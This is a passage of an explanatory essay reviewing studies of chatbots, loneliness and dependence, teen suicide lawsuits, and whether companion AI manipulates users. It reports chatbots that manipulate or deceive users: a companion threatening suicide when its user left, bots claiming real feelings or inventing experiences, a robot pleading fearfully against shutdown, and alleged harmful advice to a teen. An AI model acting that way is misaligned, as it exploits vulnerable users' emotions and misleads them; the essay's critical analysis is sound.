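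None of these comparisons shows whether the robotics matter, because a visitor with a soft toy might have done as well. Wendy Moyle's team in Australia tested this with 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes, in a trial published in 2017. Some residents spent time with the robot seal Paro, some with a Paro that had its robotic functions turned off, and the rest had their usual care. The working seal held residents' attention better than the inactive one. On some measures, it also improved mood and agitation more than usual care did, but not more than the inactive seal did. A much cheaper soft toy might therefore be enough for a care home that mainly wants calmer residents.

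Healthy adults may respond differently to toys. Saunders and colleagues describe an experiment in which 58 people in a stressful situation stroked a rabbit, a turtle, a toy version of one of them, or nothing. Stroking a live animal reduced anxiety, even though the animal was unfamiliar. Stroking a toy had no more effect than stroking nothing, so touch alone was not enough to calm these people.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

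De Freitas and his colleagues ran the main experiments on chatbots and loneliness. In one, people spent 15 minutes on one of five activities and rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale. The chatbot was an early version of Jessie, which the team later used in the experiments on farewells. The last column gives the change in standard deviations (d). Psychologists usually call a d of about 0.2 small.

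| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 lower |
| Talking to a chatbot they thought was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 lower |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 lower |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 lower |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | 0.15 higher |

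De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the chatbot relieved loneliness as well as a person did. Average loneliness fell by almost the same amount in both groups, but groups of about 50 are too small to rule out a real difference. The person was another paid online worker with no particular reason to be kind, so the chatbot was compared with a low standard of human company. The effect of YouTube just missed statistical significance (p = 0.064), which does not by itself show that the chatbot worked better.

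The groups were not entirely random either. If the software could not find someone a human partner within a minute, it moved them to the group with the disguised chatbot. The researchers analysed only the 37% of that group who believed they had talked to a person. They also excluded about half of all participants for failing a confusing question about the instructions, although the results were similar with them included.

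In one of their later, larger experiments, 1,381 people each talked to one of three chatbots built on the same language model. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a conversation with a caring companion (d = 0.30) and by 2.1 points after one with a formal assistant instructed to avoid emotional responses. Loneliness did not fall with a chatbot that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and converting units.

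People also rated how heard they felt, with items such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". The averages were 71 out of 100 for the companion, 25 for the assistant and 12 for the limited chatbot. In a mediation analysis, feeling heard explained more of the companion's advantage than the chatbot's perceived competence did. That explanation is plausible, but people gave these ratings after the conversation, and someone whose mood had improved for another reason might also rate the chatbot as a better listener. The published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness (2026)*, adds that neither distraction nor talking about oneself was enough to explain the relief.

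Asking people about loneliness before a conversation might prompt them to report an improvement afterwards, so the team ran another experiment with 713 people and asked only at the end. Average loneliness was 25.6 after talking to the companion and 36.9 after using the limited chatbot. The earlier question therefore probably didn't create the effect, although the limited chatbot may have lowered people's spirits by refusing to talk about anything but grammar.

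The researchers tested whether the relief builds up by having 314 people talk to a GPT-4 version of Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week. This version retained details from previous days. Loneliness fell after every session, from an average of 36.6 to 30.7. A comparison group of 362 people only answered the loneliness questions each day.

Over the week, the chatbot users' loneliness fell at about the same rate as the comparison group's, perhaps because people in both groups found the daily questions supportive or got used to them. It should have fallen faster among the chatbot users if the relief had accumulated. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%, compared with 14%), but the results were similar when the researchers included them. De Freitas now describes the effect as acute relief, not a lasting improvement.

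### A supportive chatbot or a random student

Ruo-Ning Li and her colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested whether daily conversations reduce loneliness over a longer period. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), they randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence about their day.

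Only the students who texted another student were less lonely at the end. Those who texted Sam were about as lonely as those who wrote the daily sentence, although they reported less negative mood after chatting than the writers did.

Li's team used a GPT model to rate about 2,000 daily conversations, and the chatbot, Sam, scored higher on empathy and engagement than the human partners. But students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that people also need to give support, because this makes them feel that they matter. The experiment did not test this directly, and the human partners differed from Sam in many other ways.

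One difference is that another student can become a friend. Li told Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?* that about a third of the human pairs exchanged contact details. When the chat rooms stayed open for an extra week, 33% of the human pairs kept using them, compared with 14% of the students who had Sam and 3% of the writers. A new student who has met a possible friend has good reason to feel less lonely, regardless of how supportive the messages were.

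De Freitas has two objections to the comparison. He says it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations, but Li told Hepburn that it did, and that students could pick up a subject from days before. His stronger objection is that the human pairs met briefly in person before they started texting, which may have given them a degree of trust that students could not have with Sam. An experiment in which the human pairs never met would show how much this mattered.

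As Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, most of the students were also not very lonely to begin with. They lived among thousands of other people in the same situation. A housebound widower may have nobody comparable to text, so his alternative to a chatbot could be television. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, told UBC that AI companions might still be valuable to more isolated people, such as the elderly.

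The two sets of results are compatible, because a chatbot could relieve loneliness after each conversation without making someone less lonely over the long run. De Freitas and colleagues measured how lonely people felt immediately before and after a conversation, whereas Li's team compared loneliness at the beginning and end of two weeks. Li told 404 Media that people do say they feel better if researchers ask them right after a chat.

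### Which benefits need attachment

Most of the benefits in these experiments appeared too quickly to depend on attachment. Attention from an unfamiliar chatbot or contact with an unfamiliar animal was enough to give people brief relief. Attachment could still matter in harder times, because someone in serious trouble may want a particular dog or chatbot.

Having something to look after may help even without a strong bond. Beetz and colleagues describe an experiment in which 144 residents of a home for the elderly each had a canary, a plant or nothing to look after for three months. Depression fell and quality of life improved in the canary group. Routine can't be the whole explanation, since plants also need regular care. The result fits Li's idea that people benefit from giving as well as receiving, though the canary's singing may also have helped.

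Exercise depends even less on the bond, because a dog needs a walk whether or not its owner is attached to it. Saunders and colleagues cite Australian research in which dog owners were more likely than other people to exercise for at least 90 minutes a week. Some of that difference may exist before the dog arrives. In the Sydney study, people about to get a dog already averaged 303 minutes of walking a week, compared with 220 among those who had agreed to wait and 252 among those who didn't want one. The groups were small and their walking times varied widely, so the gap could be chance. Attachment might still help an owner keep walking on wet mornings, or make them more willing to keep a dog that has become a nuisance.

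Dogs also bring their owners into contact with other people. In one experiment that Beetz and colleagues describe, a woman stood in public alone or with a dog, a teddy bear or a plant while researchers recorded how 1,800 strangers reacted. People ignored her most when she was alone. The teddy bear and the plant helped a little. An adult Labrador and a Labrador puppy attracted the most smiles and conversations, and a Rottweiler attracted fewer. The effect did not require the woman or the strangers to be attached to the dog.

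Some of these encounters lead to friendships. Powell and colleagues found that after eight months, 82% of the new owners in Sydney had got to know people in their neighbourhood through their dog, and 35% counted someone they had met this way as a friend. The researchers did not ask the other groups how many neighbours they had met in that time, so the dog's contribution is uncertain. But walking a dog every day, on the same streets and at the same times, would plausibly lead to such friendships.

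No companion AI seems to have been shown to do the same. The robot dog that got women with dementia talking to a visitor comes closest, but the visitor was already in the room. Among chatbots, the best evidence is the six-week experiment with a wellness companion that De Freitas cites. Its users felt more connected to their university, but that is different from making a friend there. A chatbot can suggest going for a walk, but its user can ignore the suggestion and keep chatting, whereas a dog that isn't taken out will eventually soil the house.

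## Dependence on companion AI

Someone who feels less lonely after every conversation with a chatbot has a good reason to go back. Relying on it may be no worse than phoning a sister after every bad day, but it can become problematic dependence.

Heavy users of companion AI are often lonely, but that doesn't show that the AI caused their loneliness. De Freitas cites a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, which found that 90% were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. Many of them were presumably lonely before they downloaded the app. Trials that randomly assign chatbot use avoid this problem, and surveys that follow the same people over time can at least show whether the loneliness or the use came first.

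### How comfort could turn into dependence

The simplest path to dependence is repeated relief. A man who is anxious about work opens the app and feels calmer within minutes. The relief rewards him for opening it, so next time he does it sooner and over a smaller worry, and he gets less practice at calming himself. If users become dependent this way, mood records taken several times a day should show that they open the app after bad moods, and after milder ones as the months pass.

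A chatbot can also take up time that someone would have spent with other people. An hour with it may replace a call to a friend, and someone who makes fewer calls may become more awkward on the phone and make fewer still. If this happens, contact with people should fall before loneliness rises. After the person gives up the chatbot, contact should recover quickly if they had lost only time, but slowly if they had lost skill or confidence. But chatbots don't necessarily erode social skills. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment by Elizabeth Dunn and her colleagues in which people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with an AI were more likely to go on to have it.

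Users could also become dependent through caregiving capture, in which they give a chatbot care that would otherwise go to friends or family. If so, their use should depend more on the chatbot's displays of need than on their own moods. De Freitas predicts that guilt and responsibility will help explain why some users withdraw from people, even after researchers account for how much comfort those users seek from the AI. Nobody seems to have tested this.

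Finally, people can come to want something more strongly while enjoying it less, as happens in some addictions to drugs or gambling. If dependence on a companion AI develops this way, the same person should report that conversations are getting duller and that they would be sadder to lose them.

These paths can overlap, and people on different paths could get the same score on a questionnaire that measures only how much they need their chatbot. Most of the longer studies measured loneliness and contact with people, so they are most useful for judging whether chatbots displace human company.

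### Heavy use in the MIT and OpenAI trial

The best-known trial came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

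The March 2025 version reported several differences between the groups, including less loneliness and dependence among people who used voice. But a later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. News stories that say the trial showed that voice is safer than text, or the reverse, rely on results that the researchers no longer report.

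In both versions, people who chose to use the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than lighter users who had started at similar levels. This is a correlation, because nobody assigned people to heavy use. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for that reason alone.

The "heavy" users were also heavy only relative to the other participants, and few participants probably resembled a devoted Replika user. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. After the first week, the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

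Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using a chatbot makes people lonelier. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time with other people. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

### Trials that compare AI with ordinary life

A much larger French trial had the comparison group that Fang's trial lacked. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked one group of adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other group carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026).

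The people assigned to talk to AI enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier than the comparison group. They also became less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, ate more meals alone, and spent less time in person with friends and family. Because the researchers assigned the conversations, prior loneliness can't explain these differences. These results are the strongest evidence so far that personal conversations with AI can displace human company.

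It is less clear that the AI itself was responsible. The participants had to talk about their own lives every day for a month, and keeping a daily diary about the same problems might also have made them dwell on their troubles. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations may prolong rumination or reinforce grievances, leaving people less inclined to go out. A third group that wrote about personal matters without AI would help separate these explanations. The comparison group could also keep using AI as usual, so the trial compared more personal use of AI with less, rather than with none.

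Smaller trials have found less harm. De Freitas describes one by Guingrich and Graziano, in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. In UBC's two-week experiment, students who texted a chatbot ended up no lonelier than those who wrote a daily sentence. Neither result contradicts the French one, because trials this small could easily miss a small effect that shows up among 12,000 people.

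PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports a longer study in which people who used Replika were less lonely and less socially anxious than a control group after one, three and five months. They had also become more confident in social situations, whereas one would expect the opposite if chatbots eroded social skills. This is a good reason not to assume that harm builds up over time, but the study needs repeating, especially since the French trial found harm within a month.

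Another way to test whether AI displaces human contact is to have people stop using it. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a two-week break from AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with a one-day break, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the break ended. People who took the longer break also saw more people in person. About 8% of them said they had turned to people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas.

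Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so chatbots can apparently displace human contact without anyone becoming emotionally dependent on them. The loneliness effect was larger among people who had had their accounts longer, but no larger among those who spent more time on AI each day, which doesn't fit a simple rule that more use does more harm.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Participants knew what they were giving up and may have expected to feel better. They could earn $80 for completing the long break but less than $6 for the one-day break, and more of the long-break group stayed to the end of the trial (86%, compared with 74%). Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the dropouts and got similar results, but an effect this small is sensitive to such differences.

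### A year of companion use

Month-long trials can't show how a relationship develops over a year. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. Before each survey, between 26% and 30% had used a chatbot for social purposes, a category that included asking for advice on life decisions.

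People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who increased this use also tended to feel more isolated in the following survey. Loneliness and social use of chatbots therefore seem to reinforce each other.

The evidence that chatbot use increases isolation is weaker than the evidence that isolation increases chatbot use. Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted later chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted a fall in connection. Dunn argues that feelings of isolation change more easily than people's overall view of their social lives. That is reasonable, but the effect could also be a false positive, since it appeared with only one of the two measures. Folk and Dunn called their analysis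 exploratory and urged caution.

De Freitas criticises both this survey and Fang's trial for lacking a control group without AI. The objection is more damaging to Fang's trial, because most people in the survey did not use chatbots socially at any given time, so Folk and Dunn could compare users with non-users. But they did not assign people to these groups at random, so another change in people's lives could have caused both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

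In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a dedicated companion app, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 (about a quarter) had stopped using chatbots, so regular use does not always become a lasting habit.

People who had used chatbots most intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them later. They also tended to use them more for companionship and to reveal more about themselves, even after the researchers accounted for how much they had done so at first. Intensive use may therefore lead to an emotional relationship that the user wasn't originally looking for.

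People who were more involved with chatbots at the end of the year also spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbot use displacing time with people. In their model, each standard deviation of more intense use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 more wellbeing. The indirect link between use and wellbeing is the product of the two, only about −0.02.

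Even that small link may not mean that involvement with chatbots affected wellbeing. The researchers asked about time spent with people only in the second survey, so they couldn't check whether it had fallen after users became involved with chatbots. The same pattern would appear if users lost touch with friends during the year and then turned to Character.AI. Users' involvement at the start had no significant direct link to their wellbeing a year later.

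Nearly two-thirds of the original group also dropped out, mostly because they had left the website the researchers had recruited them from. People with lower wellbeing were more likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they had measured between people who returned and people who dropped out, but the heaviest chatbot users, who matter most for a study of dependence, were the least likely to return.

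A shorter study suggests that experienced users can adapt to a new chatbot quickly. *How AI Companionship Develops* followed 110 people who already had AI companions while they talked to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but by the third week their views of the two had begun to converge.

If users can transfer their feelings this easily, some of them may be dependent without being attached. But users can see two chatbots in a similar way without needing both, and people who had never used a companion might have responded differently. The study had no group without AI, and its design is better suited to studying how people come to see a chatbot than to studying harm.

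### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Most trials vary either whether people use a chatbot or what they talk about with it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activity to push its replies in a particular direction. Adding the vector made the model warmer, more personal and more inclined to claim feelings, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal.

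The team created five versions of Meta's Llama model, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with the ordinary model at 0. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional or political topics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

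In the first session, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired a little of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more. A company that tests its chatbot only in single conversations would therefore overestimate how much users will enjoy a warm version after a month.

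Attachment, by contrast, increased. The team measured it by asking participants each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Sadness averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones. People who had used the warm versions also intended more strongly to seek AI companionship in future.

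Declining excitement is normal in human relationships too, and doesn't by itself suggest dependence. In a good friendship, though, people come to understand each other better as the novelty wears off. Here, users' sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the warm versions.

Enjoyment and attachment both peaked at a moderate warmth setting of about +0.5, perhaps because stronger displays of emotion seemed false. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 would sit at about +0.28 on their scale, so ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the peak. Memory made little difference to enjoyment, which is surprising given how often users in interviews say that being remembered made them feel cared for. The warm versions may have made people feel remembered anyway, since they seemed more personalised even when they had no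 memory of past chats.

The team also tested whether people would act on their feelings. At the end of the month, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Participants' odds of doing so were about twice those of people in the single-conversation trial, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two trials. Those who said goodbye had also reported much more sadness about the end of the conversations than those who didn't, so politeness may not have been their only reason.

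Kirk and colleagues' most quoted result comes from sorting individuals by whether their liking for the AI and their sadness at separation rose or fell over the month. Both rose in 45% of people. In 23%, liking fell while sadness rose, a pattern the team calls a signal of "dependency formation".

That 23% is less alarming than it seems. Sadness rose in 68% of people and liking fell in 41%, so about 28% would have shown both if the two had changed independently. Wanting and liking therefore tended to move together. Sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access, and people can be sad about that without being unable to stop using the AI.

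The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the dependency pattern. When the conversations were also emotional, as they usually are with a companion, it was about one more for every 11 people. This pattern may lead to dependence, but the trial did not test whether anyone lost control of their use or neglected other parts of their life.

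Using a warm version of the AI for a month did not measurably improve or damage people's emotional or social health compared with using a cold one. Emotional conversations left people with slightly worse emotional health than political ones did (0.06 standard deviations). Compared with people who had only one conversation, those who discussed politics improved, and those who discussed their feelings stayed the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that people who discussed their feelings missed out on a benefit more than they were directly harmed. The trial had no group without AI, and the group that had one conversation is only a rough substitute.

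### Who may be at higher risk

De Freitas singles out adolescents because their sensitivity to social approval develops faster than their impulse control. In a survey he cites, a third of American teenagers had chosen to discuss something important with an AI companion instead of a person. That is a plausible early sign of displacement, but a teenager might sensibly ask a chatbot about something they are too embarrassed to tell a parent. The French trial, Kirk's trials and the two year-long surveys all studied adults, so they provide almost no direct evidence about teenagers.

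People with anxious attachment worry that others will leave them, so they repeatedly seek reassurance. A chatbot can provide it at any hour, however often they ask. This might calm them, or it might reinforce the habit. Their friends would also seem less responsive by comparison. De Freitas adds that sudden updates could make users anxious about a companion they had found reliable.

In Fang's trial, people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were lonelier at the end. This finding is sometimes cited as evidence here, but this tendency is different from anxious attachment, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. In the same analysis, people who had used companion apps before the trial became more dependent on the chatbot, as did those who trusted it more.

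People with few friends may also be at risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among users with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. These users may have turned to AI because they were already struggling, and they could also gain the most from extra company. Dunn says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people. She compares chatbots to crisps, which are worth eating if someone is starving but shouldn't replace proper meals.

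### Deaths and lawsuits

Several families have blamed chatbots for their children's deaths. The best-known case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in federal court that October. Her complaint alleges that he became dependent on Character.AI's chatbots, including one based on a character from *Game of Thrones*, and withdrew from the rest of his life. It also alleges that the company designed the product to have this effect and failed to protect children from it.

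In May 2025 the judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim, so the ruling did not establish what caused Setzer's death. In January 2026, court filings showed that the companies had agreed to settle Garcia's case and several brought by other families, which would end the cases without a court deciding whether the allegations are true.

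Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in a state court that August. They allege that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. They also allege that it discouraged him from telling his mother how he felt and gave him harmful information. OpenAI denied responsibility in its response that November. It said that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times.

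The allegations in both cases describe something close to problematic dependence, since the boys are said to have relied more and more on a chatbot while their lives got worse. They also concern how a chatbot responds to someone in danger. That is a separate failing, because a chatbot could give a dangerous answer to a first-time user and a safe one to a heavily dependent user.

Individual cases can't show how often chatbots contribute to a death or prevent one. In the survey of Replika users that De Freitas cites, 30 of the 1,006 students said, without being asked directly, that the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Their accounts can't establish what would have happened without Replika, but they suggest that the same kind of product could endanger some vulnerable users and help others.

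### The limits that a dog sets

People can depend too heavily on a dog as well. An owner may turn down invitations because the dog hates being alone, or rely on it so much for comfort that they stop seeking comfort from people. A dog can create dependence in some of the same ways a chatbot does, by bringing quick relief and making its owner feel needed.

A dog's own needs limit how much its owner can depend on it. It sleeps for much of the day, gets bored and wants to go out, and looking after it brings its owner into contact with other people. A dog also can't discuss its owner's worries, so an owner who wants advice or an argument has to find a person.

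Owners have a real duty to their dogs, so feeling guilty about leaving a dog alone all day is usually reasonable. A chatbot that says it has been lonely has not gone without food or exercise. An owner can also meet a dog's needs and then leave with a clear conscience, but a chatbot can make a new appeal each time its user tries to go.

These limits can fail to protect a dog's owner from dependence. Someone who works from home and avoids people could spend nearly every hour with a dog, and a chatbot that encourages its user to see friends might do that person more good. It is reasonable to infer that a dog's limits protect its owner, but no trial seems to have tested this by comparing dependence on dogs with dependence on chatbots.

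## When eliciting attachment is manipulation

Dogs may win people's care by triggering responses that evolved for children, and hardly anyone thinks dogs wrong their owners by doing so. A robot or chatbot that triggers the same responses seems no worse. Its users also know it is a machine, since most bought or downloaded it. If they enjoy the bond and nobody has lied to them, the company seems only to have made a product that people love.

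This defence is right that eliciting attachment isn't wrong in itself. People dress up for dates and try to be good company, and few of them would call it manipulation. But the defence would excuse too much, including the Character.AI companion that threatened suicide when its user tried to leave. That threat also set off a natural human response, and the user knew that the companion was a machine.

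The comparison with dogs is also weaker than it looks. Nobody can reasonably blame a dog for the effect its face has on people, because it doesn't know about it, but designers can find out what effect a face has and choose whether to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives the example of a crowded train, where passengers can't help bumping into one another. That doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, people will respond to babyish faces and needy voices whatever anyone does, but someone who deliberately exploits that response still has to justify it.

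### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, but disagree about what it is. The encyclopedia sorts most accounts into three groups:

- Manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. In an influential version, it is hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice.
- Manipulation is trickery. It gives someone a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, such as guilt when they have done nothing wrong.
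- Manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion, such as nagging, sulking or emotional blackmail.

Each account misses some cases of manipulation. A guilt trip is rarely hidden, and nagging doesn't trick anyone. Some philosophers therefore think that no single definition will work. Anne Barnhill suggests that in practical cases, identifying what is objectionable about a particular influence matters more than agreeing on a definition. That approach is the most useful for companion AI, because a product can mislead its users without pressuring them, or the reverse.

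Manipulation may also be justified. Suppose a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. Many people would forgive the friend, though it would have been better to help her honestly. A chatbot that used a little guilt to get someone to a doctor's appointment might deserve similar leniency.

It is less clear whether manipulation requires intent. Training and product tests can make a chatbot clingy without anyone at the company intending or noticing it. The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are negligent because they don't care whether their method of influence shows people a good reason to do what the manipulator wants. This seems the right standard for companies, because otherwise a company could escape the charge of manipulation by never reading its chatbot's conversations.

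### Deception and make-believe

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, argued that it is wrong to design robot pets as companions. He was writing about the first Aibos, which Sony advertised as having "real emotions and instincts". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Much of the value of a pet depends on its having a mind. A walk with a dog is a shared experience only if the dog experiences it too.
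2. Robots have no experiences, so they can imitate affection but can't return it.
3. People who love a robot as they would a dog must therefore believe, at least subconsciously, that it loves them back.
4. People have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately, and they breach it when a delusion leads them to put time and energy into a worthless relationship.
5. Designers who intend or can foresee this delusion do their customers a wrong.

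Sparrow compares robot pets to a virtual-reality machine that convinces nursing home residents they are going to dances and skiing. He says few of us would accept the machine as an answer to the residents' loneliness, even if they chose to stay connected to it. He does not object to robots as entertainment, on a par with television.

The third step is the weakest. Sparrow accepts that people will usually know their pet is a robot, so he has to attribute a hidden false belief to anyone who still loves it. But people cry over characters in films without believing, even subconsciously, that the characters exist. In *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, Rodogno denies that feelings for robot pets must involve the sentimentality Sparrow deplores. *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions* (Krueger and Roberts, 2024) describes conversations with AI as elaborate make-believe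 in which people imagine that the AI has a life of its own. Some users describe their feelings in a similar way. One member of the Reddit community studied in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) wrote, "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him."

In Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, Tom Roberts has since argued that people have few qualms about switching off a chatbot or wiping its memory because they are engaged in make-believe and know that "little is at stake, morally speaking". That is probably true of most users, but some have serious qualms. One man interviewed by Manoli and colleagues doubted that ChatGPT was alive but said deleting the app would feel like "killing it". An Aibo owner in The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* knew her robot had no feelings, but felt so guilty about selling it that she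 turned away a buyer with $850 in hand. In an experiment described in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, people were more likely to leave a small robot switched on if it objected fearfully to being turned off, and many cited compassion. These people may not have been deceived, but they still felt guilty despite the make-believe.

Make-believe also works as a defence only if the company keeps up the pretence. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) points out that when a character in an adventure game apologises, the apology is part of the story. But Replika's website advertised "the AI companion who cares", which invites customers to expect a companion who really does. Some chatbots deny that they are pretending. One told a participant in Chen and Hiniker's study that it did not want her merely to believe in its existence, because its existence was "simply the truth".

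Conversations with chatbots also mix fact and fiction in ways a novel does not. Another participant felt lonely while travelling and sent her chatbot companion a photograph of where she was. It recommended a Hunan restaurant nearby and said it had eaten there on a business trip. She found the restaurant but knew the trip was invented. She felt less lonely anyway, so no harm came of it. But a user who trusts a companion's restaurant tips may also trust its medical advice.

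People who know that a robot is a machine can still be wrong about what it can do, so telling users that they are talking to an AI does not correct these mistakes. In Stanford University (2023), the researcher Kerstin Fischer gives the example of a robot maths tutor, which parents can't leave alone with a child because it won't notice if the child is choking. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue that an illusion of sentience or understanding can lead people to trust robots with the care of vulnerable people.

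But Sparrow condemns too much. Prescott writes in *Robots are not just tools* that if any use of a robot as a companion is deceptive, a rule against deceiving vulnerable users could prohibit companion robots altogether. If a lifelike appearance were enough to deceive, dolls and puppets would be deceptive too, according to IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2011). Russell Blackford's 2012 reply to Sparrow, listed on PhilArchive, adds that people may need some false beliefs about reality to be healthy and successful, so it is unclear how strongly we should insist on truth.

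An AI companion does not deceive people merely by seeming alive. The charge of deception is much stronger when the companion makes a specific false claim that its user has no reason to treat as fiction, especially if the user then spends money or gives something up because of it. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) concludes that treating chatbots as fiction leaves the ethical concerns unresolved. Those concerns include dependency and exploitation, which can occur even when no one holds a false belief.

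### Influence that people don't notice

Someone can know that a chatbot is a machine without knowing how it influences them. They may notice that it ends its replies with a question, but not realise that the company kept this habit because people who got the question stayed longer.

Hidden influence can't be the whole problem, though, because much of it is harmless. The proportions of a puppy's forehead make it appealing, but few dog owners think about them. A pleasant voice makes people more comfortable without their knowing why. Appeals to emotion can also help people reason well, as when a photograph of a diseased lung makes a smoker take seriously a danger they already knew about.

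A better test for manipulation is whether users would want the influence if they thought about it calmly. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* compares some designs to giving a cigarette to a person who wants one now but also wants to stop smoking. By this test, a companion may nag someone to exercise if they asked it to, but may not keep them up until two in the morning when they have said they want to sleep. It isn't enough to ask whether the influence would still work if the company explained it. The ChatGPT user who complained of being seduced into resubscribing had noticed the flattery and was swayed by it anyway.

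### Vulnerable users

Some philosophers define manipulation partly as playing on a person's weakness, and loneliness is an obvious weakness for an AI companion to play on. But selling something to lonely people doesn't by itself exploit them, any more than selling hearing aids exploits deaf people. Selling becomes exploitation when the seller uses a customer's weakness against them.

A chatbot is unusually well placed to do this because its users tell it what they are afraid of. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her companion that her parents didn't support her going to a concert. It replied that they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to stay by her side even if other people didn't understand her. A good friend could say much the same, but probably wouldn't mind if she made up with her parents. A company that earns more the more she talks to its app, however,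 has a reason to have the app keep portraying her parents as people who don't understand. One reply can't show whether this is happening, but a long run of conversations might, if the companion regularly made other people seem less worth talking to.

Concern for vulnerable users can also go too far. The encyclopedia notes that people sometimes use the charge of manipulation to dismiss other people's choices, especially when those people have less power. A housebound widow who enjoys her chatbot and understands what it is may need protection from particular tactics, but that is no reason for others to treat her enjoyment as a mistake.

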